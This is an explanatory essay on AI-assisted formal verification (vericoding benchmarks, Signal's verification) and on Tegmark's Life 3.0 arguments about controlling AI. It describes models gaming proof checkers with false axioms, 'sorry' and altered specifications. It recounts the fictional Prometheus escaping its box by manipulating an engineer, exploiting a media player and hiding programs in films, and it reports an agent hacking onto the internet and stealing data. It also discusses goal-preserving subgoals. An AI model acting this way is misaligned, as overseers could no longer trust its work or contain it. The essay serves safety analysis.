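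A language model answered with a program that always returns an empty list. No number is in an empty list or occurs in it exactly once, so both halves of the condition are false for every x and the condition holds. For [5, 3, 5], the specification accepts [], [3], [5] and [3, 5]. The model's proof was valid. The specification should have required every number in the original list to occur exactly once in the result, and no other number to occur there. The task file also contained an ordinary test, which the program would have failed.

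### DafnyBench and the 2025 benchmark

DafnyBench (2024), by Chloe Loughridge, Tegmark and others, tested the easier skill of verifying an existing program. In each of its 782 tasks, a model receives Dafny code with its specification and adds the hints that the checker needs. The best model in June 2024, Claude 3 Opus, succeeded on 68%. Bursuc and colleagues repeated the test a little over a year later and reported that at least one of several models solved 96% of the tasks. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, solved 89%, which is the fairer comparison with 68%.

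For their own benchmark, Bursuc and colleagues collected programming exercises, existing verification problems and the documentation of mathematical software. They used language models to translate many of the specifications between the three languages. Of the 12,504 specifications, 10,868 passed compilation, formatting and quality checks. Nine models tried the tasks without special training. Each had five attempts per task, or ten for arithmetic on very large numbers, and received the checker's error messages after each failure.

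| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,334 | 2,166 | 2,361 |
| Best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Solved by at least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| The same, for arithmetic on very large numbers | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |

The paper's headline figures of 82%, 44% and 27% come from the third row, so someone using only one model should expect the lower figures above it. The table leaves out 4,006 Lean tasks with weaker specifications, which Bursuc and colleagues counted separately. Of those, 41.8% were solved by at least one model. The last row matters most for security, because cryptography relies on arithmetic with very large numbers.

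Bursuc and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences between languages. Verus programs use the processor's own number types, so a proof must also show that no calculation overflows. Language models had learned Lean mostly from mathematics rather than programs. A person writing Lean also sees the state of the proof constantly, whereas the models saw it only after each attempt. The tasks also differ somewhat between languages, because some translations went wrong. *AlgoVeri* avoids this problem by using the same algorithms, with equivalent specifications, in all three languages.

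Models wrote code easily but struggled more with the proofs. Longer solutions failed more often. Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines. Adding a description in ordinary language made no significant difference in a smaller test.

The team also read five random successes for each language and source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original, so in nearly a quarter of these cases a model had proved something other than what the task was meant to require.

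### Stopping models from cheating the checker

A model can also get a program past the checker without proving anything. Bursuc and colleagues guarded against four methods:

- **Assuming something false.** Anything follows from a false assumption, so a model could write one into its proof and finish at once. In Lean, the word "sorry" similarly stands in for a missing proof. A script rejected answers with either trick.
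- **Changing the specification.** A model could replace the conditions with one that is always true. The experiment let models fill in only the code and the proof.
- **Copying the answer.** A specification sometimes contains an algorithm. Dafny and Verus allow definitions that a proof can use but a running program cannot, which partly solves this.
- **Hiding the specification.** A model could open a comment in one section and close it in a later one, so that the checker would ignore everything between them. No model tried this.

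Lean needs further precautions because its users can add their own axioms and commands. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a set of online tools for Lean, explains that a file can therefore compile without proving the intended statement. Its strict check compares the proved theorem with a separate copy of the statement and allows only three standard axioms. But it does not verify that every definition entered Lean in the normal way, so a model could pass the check with an invalid proof by using Lean's programming features to insert an unchecked definition. Stronger tools recheck the proof separately.

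AI agents that can use the internet and run commands could also find a solution online. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) has agents work in isolated workspaces, then checks which axioms each proof uses. Such shortcuts are a practical concern because developers often train models by rewarding accepted proofs. In *Why Lean?* (2026), de Moura, Lean's chief architect, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that this kind of training is "just so good at finding these backdoors". He answers that Lean has several independent kernels, so a user can check a proof with more than one program.

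None of these measures would have caught the empty list, because that proof was valid. According to *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), most systems still depend on people to read the specifications. The paper reports surprisingly good results from randomly testing the specification itself before anyone writes the program. In the sorting example, a tester could check whether the specification accepts [] as the output for [5, 3, 5]. It does, so the tester would know the specification is too weak.

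### Larger programs in 2026

The models tested in 2025 are now old, and researchers have moved on to larger tasks. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses the vericoding benchmark to study models that learn from the checker's results. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks mostly test a single stage, such as writing the specification or the proof, and do not resemble real software development.

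*Vero* (2026) tests AI agents on building whole verified projects in Lean. One project maintains a Merkle tree, which condenses a growing list of records into a single short value, so that any change to a record changes the value. GPT-5.5 met all 79 of the project's specifications, both when it had to write the code and proofs and when it had to write only the proofs. Its longest solution had 6,052 lines, and more than half the proof text was in 99 extra theorems that it proved to break the problem into parts. Tegmark and Omohundro had expected AI to find long proofs in this way. But this is only one project, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5.5 succeeds. The project was also translated from an existing Dafny program, so GPT-5.5 may have seen related proofs in training.

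De Moura describes another case in which a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used program for compressing data, into Lean. It then proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file smaller than about a gigabyte. The theorem does not require the compressed file to be smaller, so a program that left the file unchanged would also satisfy it. The converted program had also passed zlib's ordinary tests, which cover some of what the theorem leaves out.

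### Signal Shot

In April 2026 Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, announced Signal Shot, a project to verify the Signal protocol and the Rust code that implements it. The protocol's first stage, PQXDH, lets two people agree on a shared secret even if one of them is offline. The Double Ratchet then keeps changing the encryption keys to limit how many messages a stolen key exposes.

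Lean cannot check Rust directly. A tool called Aeneas translates each Rust function into a Lean function, and people then state and prove theorems about the translation. Tegmark (2026), in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, shows the process on curve25519-dalek, a library for cryptography that Signal uses. The library calculates with numbers modulo p, where p is 2²⁵⁵ − 19. It stores each number in five parts, because a processor handles only 64 bits at a time, and the optimised code is hard to check by eye. One function takes five parts that have grown too large and rewrites the same number with smaller ones. Its theorem has three conditions:

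- The output equals the input modulo p.
- Each of the five parts is below a limit.
- The whole number is below a limit.

The limits are essential. Without them, a function that returned its input unchanged would meet the specification.

In Tegmark's slides, people write the specifications and AI agents can write the proofs. Lean checks that the proofs are correct, and people check that they are readable and easy to maintain. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes stricter rules for similar work. Agents working on proofs may not change the specifications, axioms or code without a person's approval. They first state a theorem for every function and leave the proofs blank, so that reviewers can correct the statements before the laborious work of proving them begins.

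The project has separate stages for the protocol and the individual functions, and must later connect the two because a protocol can be secure on paper while the program implements it incorrectly. By April, the foundation had added specifications and proofs in Verus alongside curve25519-dalek's Rust code and was working on a Lean version. It was still asking volunteers to help write the specifications and proofs for Signal's own library, libsignal.

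The foundation also runs VeriLib, a website that shows which functions in a project have specifications and proofs. It lists every missing proof and every axiom with a reason, so readers can check what has been assumed when software is called "verified". In Signal Shot, the assumptions include a correct translation by Aeneas and a correct compiler from Rust to processor instructions.

### A proof about Signal's machine code

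In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced its own project, which went much further. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify Signal's core cryptographic protections. Kohli and Chaudhuri also sit on the steering committee of CSLib, a Lean library that Signal Shot uses.

DeepMind's proofs are about the compiled program, meaning the instructions that an Arm processor runs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the agents first described the processor's instructions, registers and memory in Lean. About 1.2 million lines of Lean cover the reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million cover the machine code. The total of 6.5 million is about twice the figure in DeepMind's summary, so the two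 figures probably cover different things. Because the proofs start from the machine code, they don't depend on Aeneas or on the Rust compiler.

The work took four weeks. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that people and models wrote the specifications together and that experts reviewed every one. Agents also flagged 1% of the Lean code for people to check. To test the specifications, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of Signal's code. In both cases the system proved that the faulty version was insecure, so the specifications are strong enough to rule out those two mistakes. The sorting task lacked this kind of evidence.

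EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the researchers verified a small program built around parts of libsignal, for sessions between two people, and not the entire library. Libnanews' *Signal* sets out the proofs' assumptions. Readers must trust about 26,000 lines that state the security goals and describe the machine. Lean automatically checks about 250 lines of proof for each of those lines. The proofs also assume that the basic cryptographic operations work as they should.

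Signal had already undergone more formal analysis than most software. Symbolic Software (2026) reports that its founder analysed a model of the protocol in 2016 with a program called ProVerif. Such a model describes the messages that people exchange and what an attacker can do, but does not cover mistakes in the app's code. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) recounts how the verification company Cryspen helped Signal analyse and improve PQXDH from 2023, then worked on SPQR, a part of the protocol that keeps adding keys designed to resist quantum computers. The SPQR analysis included the code. Signal repeats this verification whenever a developer changes the code, according to iTnews' *Comms app Signal adds quantum-proof encryption protocol layer*.

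Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, told the press that earlier verification had covered smaller portions of the code. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that this work made DeepMind's analysis faster. Four weeks is therefore not a fair estimate for software that nobody has analysed before. Chaudhuri says in The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* that there is "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software.

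Signal Shot is still useful after DeepMind's result. A proof about one compiled program does not automatically apply to the next release, and developers cannot easily work with millions of lines about individual instructions. Theorems about the Rust functions are closer to what developers read and change. If agents can redo the machine-code proofs for every release with little effort, Signal Shot's advantage will shrink.

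### Programs that models write, not programs inside them

In vericoding, the language model writes the program as text instead of having it extracted from a network's weights, as in MIPS, so there is no need to find clean variables inside a network. For Signal, people had written the original code, and the agents worked mainly on the proofs.

The benchmark's successes support the premise that AI can find proofs that people can then check easily. They are weaker evidence for the second step of the 2023 plan, because programmers already knew how to solve the tasks with ordinary code. A model that writes a verified program for addition has, in a sense, written down something it learned, as Tegmark and Omohundro hoped. But the benchmark does not include tasks such as translating French or recognising a cat, for which no one has a specification.

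## The arguments of Life 3.0 and what the research does to them

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) recommended formally verified software to general readers, eight years before his group's vericoding benchmark. His example was seL4, an operating system core that researchers had checked mathematically against a formal specification. The passage is a small part of the book, which opens with a short story about a company's secret AI and goes on to discuss the next billion years of life in the cosmos. Five of the book's arguments bear on the group's research.

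The title *Life 3.0* refers to stages in the history of life. The behavior of simple organisms (Life 1.0) depends on inherited DNA, so they learn only over generations, through evolution. Humans (Life 2.0) also learn during their lives, which Tegmark compares to installing software, as when someone studies Spanish and adds a Spanish module (PRI, *Controlling future AI*, 2017). Life 3.0, such as an advanced AI, could also redesign its hardware.

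### Learning without a brain

In chapter 2 Tegmark argues that memory, computation and learning do not depend on any particular material. His simplest example of learning is a surface of soft clay. Repeatedly placing a ball at position 3.14159 gradually presses a valley into the clay. If the ball is later put down at 3, it rolls to 3.14159, so the clay has in a sense learned the first digits of π. Artificial neural networks are a more useful example, because they do many tasks as well as people even though their neurons are far simpler than real ones. Tegmark sees no fundamental reason why machines could not match human intelligence, though he allows that they may never do so.

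The book's most direct connection to his own research is in the same chapter. Tegmark recounts how Henry Lin, then a 20-year-old student, came to his office asking to work with him, and reports their conclusion that neural networks work well partly because the laws of physics are simple. A diagram of neurons that multiply numbers comes from their paper with David Rolnick. Tegmark also suggests that this explains why animals evolved neural networks, since a brain that has to predict the physical world needs to be good at the calculations physics requires. The group's experiments on artificial networks do not test that idea. Elsewhere the book has more to do with his advocacy. He dedicates it to the staff of the Future of Life Institute, and the epilogue is about them.

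Later research supports the claim about physical data, but photographs and text still lack a comparably simple description. The group's experiments mostly assume the claim that intelligence can exist in different materials. MIPS, the system that turns small networks into Python programs, comes closest to testing it. It took the addition method a network had learned and ran the same calculation as ordinary code, but it first had to work out what that calculation was. Tegmark could ignore that step in the book, where he only needed to establish the claim itself, but it is most of the work in his plan to replace networks with verified programs.

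One of the book's examples now looks doubtful because of the group's own findings. In chapter 3, Tegmark describes translation systems that represent each word by a list of numbers. He writes that such a system might notice that "king" differs from "queen" much as "husband" differs from "wife", but would have no idea that there is a physical world with space and time. Gurnee and Tegmark later used probes to extract places and dates from a language model, and Barenholtz used them to find a rough map of the world even in simple lists like those in the book. Language systems therefore hold more information about space and time than Tegmark supposed in 2017, though these findings do not show that they understand it.

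Early critics of the book raised the question of whether an AI understands what it learns. In the opening story, an AI learns to make successful films by watching a few hundred films and reading their reviews. Mind Matters' *How AI could run the world* (2018) remarks that the AI, unlike human authors, apparently "does not need to experience life in order to understand it". Probes cannot settle whether an AI understands, because they show only what information a network contains.

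### Four kinds of safety research

People have usually made technology safe by learning from accidents. Carmakers, for example, added seat belts and air bags after repeated crashes. In chapter 3 Tegmark argues that this approach fails once the harm from a single accident could outweigh the technology's benefits, which is why society spends more on nuclear reactor safety than on mousetrap safety. He divides the research needed for robust AI into four areas and illustrates each with past failures, most of which did not involve AI.

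| Area | What it asks | One of the book's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the system meet its requirements? | An Ariane 5 rocket exploded 37 seconds into its flight in 1996 because a number did not fit into 16 bits |
| Validation | Were the requirements and assumptions right? | In the 2010 "flash crash", trading programs assumed that a share with a reported price of one cent was worth one cent |
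| Control | Can a person monitor the system and correct it? | At Three Mile Island in 1979, a light showed that a signal to close a valve had gone out, not that the valve had closed |
| Security | Can the system resist deliberate attacks? | The Heartbleed bug remained in a widely used library for secure communication from 2012 to 2014 |

The group's work on verified software supports what Tegmark wrote about verification. Verus, one of the three languages in the benchmark, would have rejected the rocket's code unless its author had proved that the number would always fit or stated this as an assumption. The benchmark also showed how much validation matters. The program that "sorted" every list by returning an empty one passed verification because its proof was valid, but it failed validation.

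Control has benefited least from this work. The accidents Tegmark describes under this heading came from confusing displays and missing warnings. A program proven to meet its specification can still confuse its operator if the specification omits what the operator needs to know. Deception probes might one day provide such warnings for AI, if they become reliable enough.

Tegmark did foresee in the book that verification would become harder as systems that keep learning, and so keep changing their behavior, replaced ordinary software. His 2023 proposal with Steve Omohundro avoids this problem by verifying the code an AI writes rather than the AI itself. The book also contains an early version of the case for intelligible intelligence. Tegmark imagines AI judges and notes that neural networks often outperform older algorithms, but "at the price of inscrutability". He suggests that a convicted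 defendant should have the right to a better explanation than that the court trained a system on a lot of data.

Tegmark's tone on security has changed. In the book he writes that he rolls his eyes at any claim that a system is completely secure, although he says AI would have to be unhackable before anyone put it in charge of power grids or weapons. By 2023 he and Omohundro were proposing a way to meet that standard.

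### Prometheus and its box

*Life 3.0* opens with a short story about the Omega Team, a secretive group inside an AI company. Its AI, Prometheus, is especially good at programming AI systems, so it can improve itself. The Omegas start it at nine on a Friday morning and are using its tenth version by nightfall. Because they do not know how its goals might change, they keep it off the internet. They run the small programs it writes for them inside a simulated computer called Pandora's Box. For example, a program that transcribes speech receives one audio file and returns one text file, and the Omegas then erase everything it has stored. Computer games written by Prometheus would make a fortune, but the Omegas cannot tell what the code might do on customers' machines, so they sell its films instead.

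In chapter 4 Tegmark explains why Prometheus might try to escape even if the Omegas had given it good goals. He asks readers to imagine that five-year-olds have locked them up. The children forbid anything that might help the prisoner get out, so they will not even let the prisoner show them how to plant food. An adult who wanted the children to do well would have a good reason to escape. He then describes several ways in which Prometheus could do so:

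- It simulates the dead wife of Steve, a junior member of the team, and persuades him to connect her old laptop. The laptop has had no security updates since she died. Prometheus loads software onto it, which spreads from Steve's home to computers around the world, and these attack the Omegas' system from outside.
- It hides oversized chunks of data in a film. When an outdated media player copies them into memory, they overwrite part of the player's own program.
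- It leaves coded clues in a film for a viewer called Fred, who follows them, extracts a hidden program and runs it in the hope of winning a prize.

The 2023 proposal extends verification from preventing bugs to confining an AI, so it is a partial answer to this story. Engineers could rule out the attack on the media player by proving that no film file can change the player's program. Steve is harder to stop because he connects the laptop willingly. The terminal would have to refuse any device that lacked the required proof, however persuasive the simulated wife was. To stop Fred, every home computer would have to check proofs before running a program.

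Proofs would also change which products are safe to sell. The Omegas distrust programs they cannot understand and trust films because they can watch them. But a program proven to meet a good specification could be safe to use even if nobody could read it. A film would be more dangerous, because nobody knows how to specify that it will not manipulate its audience, and its images and sound leave plenty of room for hidden messages.

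The research leaves part of the book's argument unaffected. Tegmark expects a superintelligence's best escape plans to be ones people cannot imagine, and he suggests that it might discover laws of physics its guards do not know. Proofs based on known physics would not cover such an escape, and Ammann leaves such systems out of the aims of guaranteed safe AI. *Publishers Weekly*'s review of the book said that Tegmark's call for research on controlling superintelligence "sits awkwardly" beside his admission that control will be almost impossible. Provable safety gives that research a clearer method, but the criticism still applies to the most powerful systems.

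In July 2026, Tegmark went on Democracy Now! and described a real escape. He said that an OpenAI agent had worked on a task for four and a half days before finding that the best way to complete it was to hack its way onto the internet. It then broke into four other organizations, including the AI company Hugging Face, and stole data. The agent was not superintelligent, and by his account it did not need to deceive anyone like Steve. But like the AI in the book, it escaped because doing so helped with its task.

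### The Compton constant

In 2025 Tegmark's group estimated how often weaker overseers keep control of stronger AI systems. His "Compton constant" comes from this work and is, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, the probability that an all-powerful AI will escape human control. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some scientists feared that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and the test went ahead after Compton calculated that the chance was slightly less than one in three million.

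According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark put the probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90%, about 2.7 million times Compton's figure. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that he wants every company trying to build superintelligence to calculate this probability, and that he says "we feel good about it" is not enough. He hopes that if several companies used an agreed method, this would create political pressure for safety measures.

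The 90% figure is a rough judgment and should not carry the same weight as Compton's calculation. Physicists could measure how atomic nuclei behave before the test, but nobody can experiment on a superintelligence, so any estimate has to extrapolate from weaker systems. The request that companies publish an estimate is easier to defend, because outsiders could examine the assumptions behind the number.

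Such a figure should also state the period it covers. In chapter 5 Tegmark makes this point about nuclear war. If the chance of an accidental war is one in a thousand each year, the chance of at least one war in 10,000 years is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%.

A company that calculated a small Compton constant for its first year of operation would also need to calculate it for later years.

### Goals and limits

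Tegmark (2017) argues in *Friendly AI*, an excerpt from chapter 7, that the danger of advanced AI comes from competence rather than malice. An AI that is extremely good at achieving its goals will prevail over people whose goals differ. To prevent this, developers have to make it learn, adopt and retain human goals. He considered all three problems unsolved.

The first problem is that people leave most of what they want unsaid. If you ask a self-driving car to take you to the airport as fast as possible, it might get you there "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit". One approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers goals from behavior. An AI that watches a firefighter rescue a baby from a burning building could conclude that she values the baby's life, or that she was cold and wanted to warm up. It would need to see many people in many situations to tell which explanation is right.

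An AI could know people's goals without adopting them, just as you may understand a politician's aims without sharing them. Tegmark thinks developers may have only a short time to give an AI their goals. At first it is not intelligent enough to understand them, and later it may be powerful enough to refuse. A child takes years to pass through the stage in between, but a fast-improving AI might take days or hours. Some researchers hope to avoid this problem with "corrigibility", designing an AI that does not mind when people switch it off and change its goals.

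The third problem involves a 2008 argument by Omohundro, later Tegmark's co-author, that almost any goal leads to the same subgoals. Tegmark illustrates this with a game in which a robot has to save sheep from a wolf. The robot can't save any more sheep if it runs into a bomb, so it has a reason to protect itself, and it can save more if it first picks up a gun. By the same reasoning, an AI should try to keep its present goals, since a future version with different goals would not pursue them. Tegmark accepts the points about survival and resources but doubts the one about goals. In his example, an AI has the goal of getting as many human souls as possible into heaven, and then learns that there are no souls. Its goal no longer makes sense, and nobody can predict what it will do next. People also subvert goals their genes gave them, for example by using birth control.

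Provable safety replaces this approach with limits on what an AI can do regardless of its goals, such as the DNA machine's list of approved sequences. If Tegmark is right that an AI's goals may change as it learns, a safeguard that does not depend on them is sensible. The drawback is that an AI with different goals may look for gaps in the limits, while one that had adopted human goals would have a reason to point them out.

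Writing specifications then raises the same problem as learning what people want. The car that drives to the airport too fast and the program that sorts a list by emptying it both meet the stated condition but not the intended one. Specifications for narrow tasks have the advantage that people can test them before relying on them. But specifying "the good of humanity" would be as hard as teaching a machine that goal.

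The group has not tested whether AI systems adopt human goals. Marks and Tegmark's work on truth directions might eventually help people check what a system reports about its aims, but the statements they tested were about matters such as cities and numbers. Tegmark mentions Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley for its work on inferring goals. Russell reviewed *Life 3.0* for *Nature* and wrote that he was unlikely to disagree strongly with its premise. He later co-authored the 2024 framework for guaranteed safe AI with Tegmark, so he is a sympathetic reviewer, but his involvement also shows that researchers can work on inferring goals and guaranteeing safety at the same time.

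### Choosing a future

In chapter 5, Tegmark describes twelve possible futures and asks readers which they want. Conn (2017) summarizes them in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* for the Future of Life Institute. They fall into five groups.

| What happens | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| People confine a superintelligence and use it | Enslaved god |
| A superintelligence has goals that let people live alongside it | Libertarian utopia, benevolent dictator, protector god, zookeeper |
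| Something keeps superintelligence from arising or spreading | Gatekeeper (another AI), 1984 (a surveillance state), reversion (a return to simple technology), egalitarian utopia (no incentive to build it) |
| AI replaces people | Conquerors, descendants |
| People destroy themselves first | Self-destruction |

Tegmark did not choose one of the scenarios. He reported that his friends and colleagues disagreed completely, and that even people who liked a scenario found something in it that bothered them. In the enslaved god scenario, for example, people stay in control, but Conn notes that the outcome depends on how the controllers use their power. Tegmark invited readers to submit their opinions through a website. *The Wall Street Journal*'s reviewer called this attitude noble but naive.

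In the book, Tegmark doubted that humanity could choose not to build a dangerous technology. He thought only a worldwide totalitarian state could enforce such a decision, because any country that built the technology anyway would gain enough wealth and power to take over. His example is the First Opium War. Gunpowder was invented in China, but Britain had developed better guns and won. He also thought that humanity would die out without advanced technology, if only because the Sun will boil the oceans in about a billion years. In IEEE Spectrum's interview about the book, *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, he compared AI with nuclear power, which nobody would fund without also funding safety research. He wanted to speed up safety work rather than slow down AI research.

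By 2025 and 2026 Tegmark had chosen a future in which people use controllable AI tools instead of building superintelligence. In *Provably Safe AI*, he says that companies are racing to build superintelligence although they are closer to knowing how to build it than how to control it. He argues that people could cure cancer and travel to the stars with controllable tools. He says that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented a better way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write a program, which they would then verify, rather than send him up to steer.

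On Democracy Now!, he went further and said that whoever builds superintelligence first "will lose and take the rest of the world with them". He pointed out that humans are not the ones in the cages at a zoo. The zoo was one of twelve possibilities in the book, but by 2026 he was using it to illustrate what he expects from a race. His view of regulation has also hardened. In 2017 he set out arguments on both sides and quoted Elon Musk's opinion that governments needed insight into AI rather than oversight of it. In 2026 he compared the lack of AI regulation to New York dismissing its food inspectors.

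Tegmark still starts from the question of what future people want. He told PRI in 2017 that people who have no idea what future they want are unlikely to get it, and in 2026 he said it was a mistake to ask what will happen instead of what we want to happen.

The new position answers an argument in his book, that a country that builds the technology alone gains power over those that hold back. If the country would lose control of what it builds, it has a selfish reason to hold back too, and no world government has to force it. This reasoning depends on how likely the loss of control is. A race makes little sense if the probability is 90%, but some governments might accept a risk of 1%. President Trump, whose remarks Democracy Now! broadcast before the interview, said that "whoever wins with AI is going to win". The research is important to Tegmark's political argument mainly because it bears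 on this probability, and his estimate of the probability is one of the weakest parts of the research.

The group's results give only limited support to the claim that tools are enough. AI can now write and verify some programs that people know how to specify, but nobody has shown that the same method could produce a cure for cancer. Tegmark's plan also relies on very powerful networks to discover the knowledge that people then turn into verified code. While those networks run, their owners are in the same position as the Omegas, confining a system they do not fully understand.

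Critics also dispute the urgency. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* argues that AI companies are not very close to building systems that could threaten humanity, and that policymakers should spend most of their time on other risks, though it accepts that safeguards will eventually be necessary. Tegmark cites a paper he co-wrote, which scored GPT-4 at 27% of the way to artificial general intelligence and GPT-5 at 57%. Those scores suggest fast progress but do not show when AI will reach 100%, since the remaining abilities may be harder to achieve. Verified encryption and flight software are worth having whoever is right, but a worldwide agreement not to race is much harder to justify if superintelligence is decades away.
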